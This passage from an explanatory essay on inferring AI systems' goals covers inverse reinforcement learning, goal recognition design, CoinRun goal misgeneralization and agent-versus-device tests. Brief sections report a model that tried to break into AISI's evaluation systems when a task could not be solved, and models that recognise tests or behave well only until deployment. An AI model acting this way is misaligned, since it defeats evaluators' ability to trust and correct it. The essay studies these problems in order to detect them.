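The learned planners also did worse than an exact planning method when the agent was optimal, recovering only about 87 percent of the maximum reward compared with 98 percent. Shah and colleagues concluded that some knowledge of human biases will remain necessary for the foreseeable future. Knowing an agent's bias can even help an observer infer its preferences. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational agent avoids a hole whichever of two rewards is larger, while an overoptimistic one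 takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, which reveals its preference.

A system's internals can also provide evidence about its goal. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker with a very strong hand against Bob, who is betting confidently. She calls. She may want the money and judge from her cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and judge from his confidence that he has the better hand. Her move fits both goals, even though they are opposites. If Alice were a program, we could read her code to see whether it estimates her chances from the cards and calls when they are good, or from Bob's behavior and calls when they are bad. We would still need to be sure that a variable named after the chance of winning represents that chance, which is much harder to establish for a brain or a neural network.

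The pair (p, R) and its reversal predict the same behavior from the robot as it is, but they differ in what happens if someone acts on the inferred reward or changes the planner. An assistant that tried to help the perverse robot by bringing about A would achieve the opposite of the robot's goal. If a mechanic repaired the steering, the robot would head for D. Reversing the pair is therefore different from rewriting a program to minimize a penalty instead of maximizing a score, which nobody thinks gives the program a new goal.

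### Concentration over sets of equivalent goals

Equivalent goals have the same likelihood whatever the system does. Bayes' rule therefore multiplies their priors by the same factor, and their posteriors stay in the same proportion. If E is a set of equivalent goals and g is one of them,

P(g | behavior) = P(E | behavior) × P(g) / P(E)

Behavior can change only the first factor on the right. The other, P(g) / P(E), is g's share of the set before any observation.

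Suppose two observers watch the robot in the hall and consider three goals: the charger, with the original rewards; the corridor, with the shaped rewards; and staying in the hall. Both observers give staying in the hall a prior of 0.20, but they divide the remaining 0.80 differently between the other two goals. The robot's behavior is 25 times more likely under either of the first two goals than under the third.

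| | First observer | Second observer |
|---|---|---|
| Prior on charger, corridor, hall | 0.76, 0.04, 0.20 | 0.40, 0.40, 0.20 |
| Posterior on charger, corridor, hall | 0.94, 0.05, 0.01 | 0.495, 0.495, 0.01 |
| Lead of the best goal | 19 | none |
| Effective number of goals | 1.29 | 2.10 |
| Posterior on charger and corridor together | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Effective number of sets | 1.06 | 1.06 |

The first observer could report a dominant goal with a nineteenfold lead, but for her that goal already had the same lead over the corridor before the robot moved. With unlimited data, the effective number of goals would fall only to 1.22 for her and 2 for the second observer, while the effective number of sets would fall to 1 for both. Priors also affect the probability of each set, but enough evidence can outweigh them. The figures worth reporting are therefore the share of the leading set, its lead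 over the next, and the effective number of sets.

Picking one goal from a set can still be useful. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) finds all the reward functions consistent with a policy, then looks for a simple one, such as one with few nonzero entries. Here that would select the charger, because the original rewards include one nonzero number and the shaped rewards include two. This is a sensible default, but if the robot's designers had in fact rewarded it for entering the corridor, watching it for longer would not correct the mistake.

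The same problem arises, less visibly, when rewards vary continuously. *The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) infers a language model's reward as a set of weights on features of its answers. It starts from a bell-shaped prior centered on zero and treats a shrinking posterior, measured by the log-determinant of its covariance matrix, as evidence that the ambiguity is going away. Some of it may be, but the log-determinant can fall even when one weight remains as uncertain as before. Suppose there are two features whose weights each have a prior variance of 1, and the second feature never differs between the answers being compared. If the data cut the variance of the first weight to 0.01, the log-determinant falls from 0 to −4.6, while the variance of the second weight is still 1. The second weight's mean also stays at zero, which a reader could mistake for a finding that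 the model is indifferent to that feature. Comparing the posterior with the prior separately for each combination of features would show that the data did not inform the second weight.

A new situation can split a set. Suppose someone cuts a door from the hall directly to the charger. A robot that earns 10 for reaching the charger by any route will use the door, since the corridor is worth only 9. A robot that earns 9 for entering the corridor and nothing for reaching the charger will not use the door. (Strict shaping would also give the new move a reward of 10, but an observer who had summed up the goal as "get into the corridor" would not expect that.) The two goals now belong in different sets, and the 0.99 they shared can no longer be used to predict which way the robot will go.

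## Test situations that separate rival goals

Any measure of concentration depends on the situations the observer has watched as well as on the system. If goals A, B, C and D all favor turning left at a junction, watching the robot turn left there doesn't help the observer tell them apart. The posterior stays at 0.25 on each goal, and the effective number of goals stays at 4, however often the robot passes. MEG also depends on the situations because, as MacDermott and colleagues note, a larger decision problem gives more opportunity to see evidence of a goal.

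### Expected information

An observer can calculate in advance how much she is likely to learn from a situation. The expected information about the goal is

H(turn) − Σ_g P(g) × H(turn | g)

where H(turn) is the entropy of her overall forecast of the turn, and H(turn | g) is the entropy of the forecast she would make if she knew that the goal was g. The difference is the average amount by which the entropy over goals will fall once she sees the turn. For the robot, the second term is always 0.325 nats, because the robot takes the turn its goal favors with probability 0.9. If all four goals start at 0.25, three kinds of junction compare as follows:

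| Goals that favor left | Chance of a left turn | H(turn) | Expected information |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C and D | 0.90 | 0.325 | 0 |
| A only | 0.30 | 0.611 | 0.286 |
| A and B | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.368 |

The second term subtracts the unpredictability that would remain even if the goal were known, as with the expert's random moves in the jail.

The value of a junction also changes as evidence comes in. After the robot turns left at the first junction, where A and B favor left, a second pass through it is worth only 0.146 nats. The second junction, which separates A from B, is still worth 0.368 nats.

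An even split is not always the best test, because the observer may care about some goals more than others. Suppose she only wants to know whether the robot's goal is A, perhaps because A is the dangerous one. The junction where only A favors left gives her 0.286 nats of information about that question, while the even split gives her 0.119.

### Querying the states where candidates disagree

Lopes, Melo and Montesano (2009), in *Active Learning for Reward Estimation in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the learner choose which states to ask an expert about. Their algorithm does not calculate expected information. It uses a simpler score:

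1. Draw a sample of reward functions from the posterior, for example with PolicyWalk.
2. For each action in each state, list the probability that the action has under each sampled reward function. Sort these probabilities into equal bins between 0 and 1, and compute the entropy of the resulting histogram.
3. Average the entropies over the actions in each state, and ask the expert what to do in the state with the highest average.
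4. Add the answer to the data and start again.

A state scores highly when the sampled reward functions make different predictions there. The jail scores zero under the exponential rule, because every reward function predicts the same even odds there. But the score doesn't reflect how far apart the predictions are. Suppose that at one junction, two of the robot's goals predict a left turn with probability 0.9 and the other two with 0.6. With ten bins, this junction gets the same score as one where the predictions are 0.9 and 0.1, although its expected information is 0.063 nats rather than 0.368.

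In a small test, an agent's goal was to get as close as possible to 0.15 on a line of 21 points from −1 to 1. The learner started with the correct moves at three points on each end, then queried the correct moves at 0, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2. This sequence is close to repeatedly halving the interval, which is an efficient strategy. After those four queries, the learner had the right policy.

Larger tests gave mixed results. On a 15-by-15 grid with a single rewarding square in an unknown place, the learner needed about a third as many answers as one that asked about random states. On a 10-by-10 grid where every square could have any reward, choosing the questions had no apparent advantage. Lopes and colleagues explain that unstructured rewards can produce any policy, so an answer about one state gives almost no information about the others. They prove no theorem about how many questions the method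 saves.

When Bajgar and colleagues choose which demonstration to request next, they can aim to improve the apprentice's performance instead of reducing the uncertainty of the posterior. These aims can conflict, because some uncertainty about the reward makes no difference to what the apprentice should do.

### Changing the environment

Asking an expert about more states reveals more of the expert's policy in one environment, but it can't distinguish between reward functions that lead to the same policy there, as Lopes and colleagues acknowledge. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the experimenter change the environment instead.

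One example is an agent in a maze that always takes the shortest path to square x. It may value only x, or it may also value square y, which lies on one of the shortest paths. Moving the walls can separate these explanations. If the agent goes to y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4, then it must value y, and we can estimate roughly how much from the distances.

Amin and Singh first suppose that the experimenter can make any action lead anywhere, that the reward depends only on the state, and that the agent always acts optimally. Their procedure has two stages:

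1. Pair off the states. In each pair, one action keeps the agent where it is and the other sends it to its partner state, so its choice shows which of the two it prefers. One environment can test every pair at once, and each round halves the number of candidates for the best state. Find the worst state in the same way.
2. In every remaining state, offer a choice between staying there and a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and the best with probability 1 − α. Adjust α separately for each state, halving the range each time, until the agent is nearly indifferent.

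If the best state's reward is set to 1 and the worst state's to 0, a state's reward is 1 − α at the point of indifference. Amin and Singh prove that the number of environments needed to find every reward to within ε grows only as log(d/ε), where d is the number of states. For 100 states and an accuracy of 0.01, about 20 environments are enough. The only ambiguities left are those that no environment can resolve, such as the scale of the rewards. The method requires observing the agent's action in every state of each environment.

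Real experimenters have limited control over the environment. For an experimenter who must choose from a fixed list of environments, Amin and Singh propose a greedy rule. At each step, the experimenter picks the environment guaranteed to eliminate the largest volume of reward functions, whatever the agent does, and then observes the agent. Amin and Singh prove that this rule comes within ε of what the best possible strategy can guarantee with n environments, using at most n × ln(V/ε) environments, where V is the total volume of reward functions under consideration.

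They tried an approximate version on simulated agents in 10-by-10 mazes, where the experimenter could only place walls. One square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing. After 25 mazes, the largest error in any square's inferred reward averaged 0.27 for the greedy rule and 0.97 for the better of two methods that picked mazes at random. With a single maze, even the best result had an error above 5. Using many mazes, even random ones, therefore removed most of the ambiguity, and choosing them with the greedy rule removed much of what remained.

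### How long a goal can stay hidden

Expected information is an average, and an unlucky observer may learn much less. Keren, Gal and Karpas (2014), in *Goal Recognition Design*, measure the worst case. Their worst-case distinctiveness is the largest number of steps an agent can take along a shortest path to one goal while still on a shortest path to another. After more steps than that, at most one goal fits the agent's behavior. The measure does not require a prior over goals. For a version of the robot that never errs, the worst-case distinctiveness is 1 turn, because A and B both begin with a left turn and the next junction separates them.

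In one example, an airport hall has one entrance and two gates, one for domestic flights and one for international. A passenger can walk four steps straight ahead before turning toward either gate, so the worst-case distinctiveness is 4. With one well-placed barrier, every passenger's first step reveals the destination, which reduces the worst-case distinctiveness to 0 without lengthening the shortest route to either gate.

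To calculate the measure for two goals, Keren and colleagues use planning software to guide two imaginary agents, one to each goal. The software minimizes the total number of steps, but counts a step the agents take together as slightly less than the same step taken separately. The difference is too small to justify a detour, so the best joint plan keeps both agents on shortest paths and separates them as late as possible. The measure is the number of steps they take before parting. With more than two goals, it is the largest value for any pair.

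Redesigning an environment often doesn't help. Keren and colleagues searched for actions to remove that would lower the measure without making any goal harder to reach. With a limit of 30 minutes per problem, they found an improvement in 47 percent of one set of grid problems and 9 percent of a set of block-stacking problems.

The guarantee also assumes that the agent takes a shortest path and that the observer sees every step. An agent that makes mistakes, or takes a detour to hide where it is going, can keep the observer uncertain for longer. Keren and colleagues later extended the measure to such agents in *Goal Recognition Design for Non-Optimal Agents*. An AI system that behaves well in training only so that it will be deployed shares its path with a well-meaning system at least until training ends.

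### The coin at the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization, in which a trained agent keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues a goal other than the one its developers rewarded. One test used CoinRun, a simple video game in which the agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin, the only source of reward. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end" predicted the same moves. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end.

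An observer who had seen only the training levels would have had no evidence favoring one of these two goals over the other. If she had listed "reach the coin" as a candidate but not "reach the end", reaching the coin would have looked like a dominant goal.

A test score is hard to interpret without knowing what the rival goal predicts, as a later replication shows. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, trained an agent on 100,000 levels and tested it on 50,000 with the coin moved. The agent got the coin in 59.13 percent of the test levels, but a policy that only moved and jumped to the right, regardless of what was on the screen, got it in 55.50 percent, because the coin was often in its way. The gap is too large to be chance in so many levels, but Armstrong and colleagues think the trained agent may just have been better at avoiding monsters and not getting stuck. The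 agent's behavior after missing a coin was more revealing, because in one level it kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it.

The same paper promotes a proprietary algorithm from Aligned AI, the company where Armstrong worked. From unlabeled images of the new levels, the algorithm produced two candidate reward functions, one for getting the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end of the level. A person could choose between them by comparing one example image for each. After further training on the coin reward, the agent got the coin in 71.70 percent of levels. Without any human choice, an agent that maximized the average of the two candidate rewards got it in 65.42 percent.

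Ruling out one rival goal leaves others. "Reach the end" could mean moving right or getting to the wall, so Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went through it every time, which favors "move right". The agent also had a critic, a component that estimated future reward during training. The critic gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to those values. An observer would therefore have inferred "move right" from the agent's moves but "get to the wall" from the critic's estimates.

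In another test, the researchers trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. The agent went to the gem in 89 percent of 102 trials, so it had learned the color rather than the shape.

Situations that separate rival goals are useful in training as well as in testing. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2 percent of training levels, the agent went for the coin far more reliably. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) also reports that an agent trained with coins spread over the last fifth of each level learned to collect them anywhere in the level.

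### When a system recognizes the test

A faulty test of a more recent model accidentally separated the goal of solving the task as set from the goal of getting a pass by any means. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, had misconfigured a cybersecurity task so that nobody could solve it, and the two goals then called for different actions. The model ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into the institute's evaluation systems. This is evidence against the goal of solving the task as set, but it is a single case, so it can't be used to estimate how often the model behaves this way.

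A further weakness of designed tests is that recent models often suspect they are being tested, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), so their behavior in tests may not represent their behavior elsewhere.

In the robot example, tests provide less information the more often the robot recognizes them. Suppose the observer gives equal odds to a robot that always serves A and a robot that serves A when it recognizes a test and D otherwise. If the second robot never recognizes a test, one turn at the first junction provides 0.368 nats of information about which robot it is. If it recognizes nine tests in ten, the turn provides 0.007 nats, about a fiftieth as much, and if it recognizes every test, the turn provides none. Disguising the tests so that it recognizes only half of them would raise this to 0.10 nats, so a few disguised tests would provide more information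 than dozens of obvious ones.

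## Whether a goal explains the behavior better than a mechanism does

A well-chosen test shows which goal on a list predicts a system's behavior best, but even the best goal may predict it badly. Suppose the robot passes 20 junctions, and its turns agree with goal A at 12 of them and with each of three rival goals at 10. With equal priors and an assumed reliability of 0.9, A's likelihood is 9², or 81, times that of each rival, so the posterior on A is 81/84, or 0.96. But A gives the whole series of turns a probability of 0.9¹² × 0.1⁸, or 2.8 × 10⁻⁹. Choosing each turn by a fair coin flip gives it a probability of 0.5²⁰, or 9.5 × 10⁻⁷, which is about 340 times higher.

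If the observer adds the coin to her list, with the same prior as each goal, the coin has a posterior of 0.997. A drops to 0.003, although it is still 81 times as probable as each of the other goals. As with the misspecified posteriors described earlier, watching for longer would increase A's lead over those goals.

Assuming a lower reliability improves A's fit a little. The fit is best at 0.6, A's actual rate of agreement, where A makes the turns 1.5 times as likely as the coin does. This is weak evidence, because the 0.6 was chosen after seeing the data and a coin would agree with A at 12 or more of the 20 junctions a quarter of the time.

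Cognitive scientists usually judge a model of an agent by how well it explains behavior statistically compared with other models, according to *On Agentic Behavioral Modeling* (2026). This comparison can show that a goal is worth attributing only if at least one of the other models has no goal. The weakest model without a goal is a coin flip, and a goal-based model may explain behavior much better than that even when the system is following a simple rule.

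### When a goal is worth attributing

Dennett considers the intentional stance worth adopting when it predicts the system better than the physical or design stance does, or about as well for much less work. He used this criterion to rule out the lectern as an intentional system.

In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) discuss some of Dennett's examples. Saying that a stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola when thrown, whereas Newton's laws do. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "it wants the room to be near the set temperature" and "if the room is too cold, it turns on the heating" are about equally simple. Their example of a game-playing computer is the part of the Go program AlphaGo that reacts only to the current board, without searching ahead. A mechanical description of it would be a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers,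 while "it wants to win at Go" takes one sentence.

Rohin Shah objects to talk of maximizing because it fits every system. Any system perfectly maximizes a utility function like the one in Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, which assigns 1 to whatever the system does and 0 to anything else. Even a twitching robot does this, though nobody would describe it as pursuing a goal. Maximizing some utility function is therefore no evidence that a system is goal-directed.

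Ronny Fernandez accepts this argument in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* but replies that the useful question is whether the utility function is the best way to predict the system. A short program can predict the twitching robot by printing "twitch" repeatedly. A program that models the world, works out the consequences of every movement and picks the one with the highest utility would be longer and no more accurate. Nobody could even write down Shah's utility function without already knowing what the robot does. Fernandez compares explaining the robot by its utility function to explaining an event by saying that the lady down the street is a witch and she did it.

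Preferring simpler explanations answers the objection because the contrived utility function has to encode all the behavior it explains. A record of 1,000 unpatterned left and right turns takes about 1,000 bits to store as a table. Describing the same turns as the pursuit of a goal takes those 1,000 bits plus a description of a planner. The goal "reach the charger" also needs a planner, but the goal itself stays short no matter how many turns it explains.

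Fernandez distinguishes between the description that saves the observer time and the one that makes the shortest program, which can differ. Shah pointed out in the comments that for many people without technical training, the best available model of their laptop is that it is pursuing some goal. By the standard of convenience, the laptop is goal-directed for them but not for the engineer who designed it. Program length doesn't depend on what the observer knows. It does depend on the programming language, but only up to a constant. That constant matters little for a long record of behavior, but for a short one it can determine which description is shorter.

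### Agents against devices

Orseau and colleagues turned the comparison into a calculation. They define a device as any rule that gives probabilities for the next output, given everything that has happened so far. An agent is a system that pursues some utility function, with occasional mistakes. Because the observer doesn't know which device or which agent she might be watching, each side of the comparison is a weighted average, or mixture:

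M_d = Σ_d w_d × P(actions | device d)

M_g = Σ_u w_u × P(actions | agent with goal u)

The weights w are priors, and they sum to 1 within each mixture. With a prior of ½ on each side, the posterior probability that the system is an agent is

P(agent | actions) = M_g / (M_d + M_g)

In the experiments, a triangle moved up, down, left or right through a grid with walls and four colored balloons. The four balloons were the candidate goals, weighted equally. For each goal, the researchers computed the best moves from every square and assumed an "ε-greedy" agent, which takes one of the best moves with probability 1 − ε and some other move with probability ε. Unlike the exponential rule, this rule makes a slight detour and a disastrous move equally likely.

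They did not fix ε in advance but averaged over all values from 0 to 1. If the agent has two options at each step and only one is best, the probability of a series of T steps that includes k best moves comes to

1 / [(T + 1) × C(T, k)]

where C(T, k) is the number of ways to choose k steps out of T. For the robot at 20 junctions, goal A now gets 1 / (21 × 125,970), or 3.8 × 10⁻⁷. The coin does only 2.5 times better, and A's posterior among the four goals falls from 0.96 to 0.33. Most of the earlier lead came from insisting on a reliability of 0.9.

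The devices' moves depend only on what is directly in front of them (a wall, an empty square or one of the four balloons) and on their last move. That gives 6 × 4 = 24 contexts, and each device has a fixed set of probabilities for the four moves in each context. If the system has made a certain move n of the N times it has been in a context, averaging over all such devices gives a probability of (n + 1) / (N + 4) that it will make that move the next time. This probability starts at ¼ and reaches 0.7 after the system has made the same move six times out of six.

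The table gives negative log likelihoods, which are minus the natural logarithm of the probability that a mixture assigns to the whole trajectory. Lower is better, and a difference of 2.3 means a factor of ten in probability.

| Trajectory | Device | Agent | Posterior on agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | 0.00 |
| Following the walls | 20.1 | 45.6 | 0.00 |
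| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | 1.00 |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 | 1.00 |
| Random moves for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | 0.08 |

The results mostly match intuition. The direct route favors the agent explanation by about 940 to 1. The clumsy route to the blue balloon favors it by about 98,000 to 1, because the balloon was hard to reach at all and the trajectory was longer. The rule "turn right when there is a wall in front" predicts the wall-follower's behavior very well, though an observer might say that it wants to avoid walls.

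The random trajectory has the same weakness as the robot's 20 junctions. Its posterior on "device" is 0.92, but guessing each move with probability ¼ predicts the trajectory better than either mixture. Guessing scores 100 × ln 4, or 138.6, which makes the trajectory about 20 times as probable as the device mixture does and 240 times as probable as the agent mixture does. The device mixture includes a device that moves at random, but that device shares the prior with all the others. For the circling system, guessing scores 34.7, so the agent mixture does worse than chance and the device mixture does far better. The posterior alone doesn't show whether a device verdict comes from a mixture that beats chance, so the chance score is worth reporting next to the other two.

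### An agent that changes its mind

In another trajectory, the triangle headed for one balloon, turned away before reaching it and went to the green one. The device mixture scored 64.5. Agents with a single fixed goal scored 92.1, because going to any one balloon didn't explain the whole route. These scores would have favored "device" by about a trillion to 1.

Orseau and colleagues then let the agent change goals. Their switching prior assigns a probability of 1/(t + 1) to a change after each step t, so the observer expects changes less often the longer she watches. This prior worsens the score of an agent that never switches by at most ln(t + 1), which is 4.6 after 99 steps. The switching agent scored 30.3, and the verdict became "agent", with odds of about 700 trillion to 1. As the triangle moved, the posterior over goals followed the change, though it settled on the green balloon only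 after the triangle had entered a corridor.

The triangle's behavior had not changed. An analyst who compares a device only with agents that have one goal can therefore mistake an agent with two goals for a device. The comparison somewhat favored the agents, because they could switch goals halfway while the devices could not switch to a different set of reactions. The scores are so far apart that I doubt giving the devices this option would have reversed the result, but Orseau and colleagues did not test it.

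### How the choice of devices affects the verdict

The device mixture in the experiment covered 4²⁴ (about 3 × 10¹⁴) strict rules and all their unreliable versions, while the agent mixture had four goals. Those goals did not include "keep circling" or "stay near the walls", so the agent mixture could hardly have explained those trajectories better than the device mixture. Averaging over ε up to 1 also includes agents that nearly always choose wrongly. With two options at each step, a system that never makes the best move for a goal scores as well on that goal as one that always does.

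Making the devices more capable doesn't necessarily improve their predictions. If each device took its exact position as input and had a separate entry for every square, it would meet only new squares on a route that never crosses itself. A mixture of such devices would then give each move a probability of ¼, no better than guessing. The original devices can learn from a straight corridor because all its empty squares count as the same context.

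One way to avoid choosing a device class by hand is to include every program, giving a program of n bits a prior of 2^(−n). This is a form of Solomonoff's prior, and a predictor that uses it learns to predict any computable behavior almost as well as the program that generates it. But these programs include a planner that accepts any goal and computes what to do. If the planner takes c bits, every agent also appears among the devices, with a program c bits longer, so M_d is at least 2^(−c) times M_g. The odds in favor of "agent" can then never exceed 2^c to 1, however long the system pursues its goal. In the long run, the odds depend on the planner's length as much as on the system.

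A speed prior, which also penalizes programs for taking a long time to run, weakens this effect but favors agents, because it penalizes the computation a device uses to plan and not the computation an agent uses. Orseau and colleagues note that everything may then look like an agent, and suggest compensating by squaring the prior on each goal, from 2^(−length) to 2^(−2 × length). The behavior gives no reason to prefer this adjustment to a larger or smaller one. They accept that the result is subjective and depends on the observer's background knowledge. In practice, a classification deserves trust if it holds under several reasonable choices of devices and priors, as it probably would for the circling triangle.

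### A wasp in a sugar trap

A goal can also explain a system's behavior less well than another goal does because the system is bad at achieving it. In *Goal-directedness*, Morgan Rogers gives the example of a wasp that drowns in a trap baited with sugar water. "The wasp wants sugar" explains its flight reasonably well, but "the wasp wants to be trapped" explains it better, since it ends up in the trap. Similarly, a weak chess program that usually loses to a strong one may seem to be trying to lose.

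Rogers's remedy is to include the system's limits in the explanation. The observer starts with her own model of the world, in which a wasp almost never leaves a trap. She then describes how the wasp's model differs from hers. In this case, the wasp overestimates its chance of getting out. She also adds a goal, bringing food back to the nest, and if necessary, limits on what the wasp can perceive and how well it can plan. Given the wasp's mistaken belief about escaping, she would expect it to enter the trap to get food.

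Limits on perception can explain other apparently irrational choices. Suppose sweet berries are worth 2 to an animal and poisonous ones −100, and it can't tell them apart. If one in fifty is poisonous, a berry is worth −0.04 on average, so the animal is better off avoiding them all. An observer who can see the difference might wrongly conclude that the animal dislikes sweet berries.

Each added limit makes the explanation more complex, so the explanation has to predict behavior better to make up for it. Suppose the wasp's mistaken belief takes 10 bits to describe, which lowers the prior by a factor of about 1,000. Both explanations predict the entry into the trap equally well, so watching wasps only at traps can't make up for those bits. But when there are no traps around, "wants to be trapped" gives the wasp no reason to prefer one place to another, so it assigns a probability of 0.5 to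 the wasp choosing a flower over a bare twig. If "wants food" assigns that choice a probability of 0.9, it gains a factor of 1.8 each time the wasp chooses the flower, and 12 such choices are enough to make up for the extra bits.

Goal-based explanations risk explaining too much. Rogers conjectures that any behavior can be explained perfectly by making just one part of the explanation complicated enough, whether that part is the goal, the system's model of the world, its knowledge or its way of reasoning. Shah's utility function complicates the goal. With a different goal, even the weak chess program might be an expert player of a slightly different game. Armstrong and Mindermann's planner that ignores rewards complicates the reasoning instead. Once the description of the system's reasoning is detailed enough to determine every move, the goal explains nothing more, even if it is still part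 of the explanation.

Other agents make it even harder to tell a system's limits from its goals. Rajcic and Søgaard describe two mice competing for a piece of cheese. When one moves away from the cheese, neither its rival nor a human observer can tell whether that mouse is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell.

### A goal for every system

*Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) presents a theory that casts doubt on the approach of *Agents and Devices*, which McGregor had earlier co-written. The theory assumes that an observer knows how a system would respond to every possible series of inputs. To interpret the system as an agent, the observer imagines an environment that reacts to the system's actions and sometimes produces a success signal, which the system can't see. This imagined environment represents both what the system believes about its surroundings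 and what it wants. The interpretation is permissible if no other behavior would have a better chance of producing the signal at least once.

Every system has at least one permissible interpretation, for example an environment in which success is equally likely whatever the system does. That is as uninformative as a reward of zero. A stricter requirement is that the system's behavior be the only best one in the imagined environment, but McGregor and colleagues prove that this excludes only randomness:

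1. If a system always responds in the same way to the same inputs, imagine an environment in which it keeps its chance of success only as long as it does exactly what it in fact does. Any departure ruins that chance for good, so its behavior is uniquely best.
2. If a system's behavior is partly random, it amounts to a mixture of non-random behaviors. The mixture can be best only if each of its ingredients is equally good, so it is never uniquely best.

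They call this "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'" for attempts to recognize agents by some special feature of their behavior, and cite Orseau and colleagues' work as an example. In the companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, they question whether agents and non-agents can be distinguished this way even in principle.

The theorem rules out a test that asks only whether some goal fits. It is a much weaker objection to a test that weighs goals by their simplicity, because the environment in step 1 has to specify the system's whole behavior. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework cannot yet determine which interpretations are better or more natural, and that it would rarely be useful to explain a real system by attributing to it the belief that it must act exactly as it does. They have shown that the distinction between agents and devices depends on the weights,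 so an observer who calls a system an agent has to defend her measure of simplicity as well as her data.

Their work also shows why goals and beliefs are hard to infer separately. Suppose a robot has to get a message through at least once. Its first attempt works with probability 0.9 and takes it to room X, where turning left would get the message through again. If the attempt fails, the robot is in room Y, where only turning right would work. It can't tell which room it is in or whether the attempt worked. The robot should turn right, because turning left helps only if the message has already got through. An observer who saw only this turn, and knew the goal but not the history, would conclude that the robot believes it is in room Y, even though the robot is nine times as likely to be in X.

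McGregor and colleagues suspect that limits on the system may help to separate good interpretations from bad ones, as they do for the wasp. For example, a driver must take the second of two identical exits but can't remember whether he has already passed one. If he always exits, he takes the first, and if he never exits, he misses both. His best strategy is to toss a coin at each exit, which succeeds a quarter of the time. Among drivers without a memory, this random behavior is uniquely best, so step 2 no longer holds. Random behavior can therefore be sensible for an agent with a poor memory, though an observer who ignores that limit would see only noise.

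### Interpreting language models

Philosophers disagree about how much a successful goal-based explanation establishes when the system is a language model. Interpretationism is the view that a system has beliefs and desires if supposing that it has them explains its behavior well. By this standard, people have beliefs and desires, unlike apples. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) uses this view to account for models that invent a new name for a new thing. A photocopier can pass on the meaning of the words it copies, but a new name has no earlier meaning to pass on. A simple explanation would be that the model intended the name to refer to something, and on an interpretationist view it could have that intention without being conscious.

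*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) takes the opposite view, that adopting the intentional stance is a practical strategy and provides no evidence that a model really has intentions. The philosopher David Chalmers avoids the dispute by speaking of quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires, which a system has if its behavior can be interpreted that way, whatever else may be true of it. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, would then quasi-desire to know more about the person it was talking to. Comparing the desire with a device explanation resolves this case, because ELIZA worked by matching keywords and filling in templates, and a list of those rules predicts its replies far better than any desire does. Being interpretable is therefore too weak a condition, for the reason Shah gave, and the interpretation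 must also explain the behavior better than the alternatives do.

A popular alternative explanation for current models is that they only predict the next word. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, call this the redescription fallacy, because it treats the objective that shaped a system as a full account of what the system does. Developers also train chatbots further, for purposes other than prediction. I would add that "it predicts the next word" is a weak description of the mechanism, since we can't use it to work out which word comes next. We could work that out from the model's weights, but there are billions of them, so the case is much like AlphaGo's. A giant table of stored conversations is no better as an explanation, since Millière and Buckner note that models produce text that was not in their training data and have a limited capacity to memorize.

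A more serious rival explanation is that the model is playing a part. Murray Shanahan argues in *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024) that simple conversational agents have no goals of their own in a literal sense, not even to help the user, but that we can usefully describe them as playing a character who has goals. Both explanations can predict the same conversation equally well. Their predictions differ when someone changes the prompt, because a new part brings new goals, while a goal of the model's own should persist. But the result of this test is hard to interpret. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* points out that changing the context easily changes a model's beliefs, and that models readily take a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. A change in behavior might therefore mean a new role, or the same goal combined with new beliefs.

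The answer also depends on what counts as the system. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that the quasi-agent a user talks to is tied to the memory of one conversation, and is distinct from the model and the hardware. On that view, a goal could dominate every turn of one conversation and be absent from the next. The model as a whole would then look like a mixture of goals, as the robot did when it took up a new goal on each trip.

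In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein treat stability as the crucial issue. They ask whether a model's outputs are consistent enough that pursuing goals best explains them, and find the evidence "not decisive". In *What are large language models doing*, Frankish (2024) concludes that even on the most generous interpretation, such models have only a limited range of mental states.

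## How well the best goal predicts behavior

The comparison between agents and devices depends on which devices the observer includes. MEG, a measure introduced by MacDermott and colleagues, avoids that choice by comparing a goal's predictions only with guessing. As a result, a simple mechanism can score well. For example, a thermostat that always switches the heating correctly gets the highest possible score for the goal of keeping the room warm.

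Systems can pursue the same goal with more or less success, so MEG covers every level of success:

1. Pick a utility function U and find the range of average utility that a system could achieve, from the worst to the best.
2. For each level in that range, find the most random policy that achieves it. This policy represents a system that pursues U with that much success and has no other tendencies.
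3. For each of these policies, average the logarithm of the probability it gives to the choices the system makes. Keep the policy with the highest average.
4. Subtract the average that guessing would achieve.

In symbols,

MEG_U(π) = max_π′ E_π[ Σ_D ( ln π′(D | situation) − ln(1/|D|) ) ]

where π is the system's policy, π′ ranges over the policies from step 2, E_π averages over what happens when the system follows π, and |D| is the number of options at decision D.

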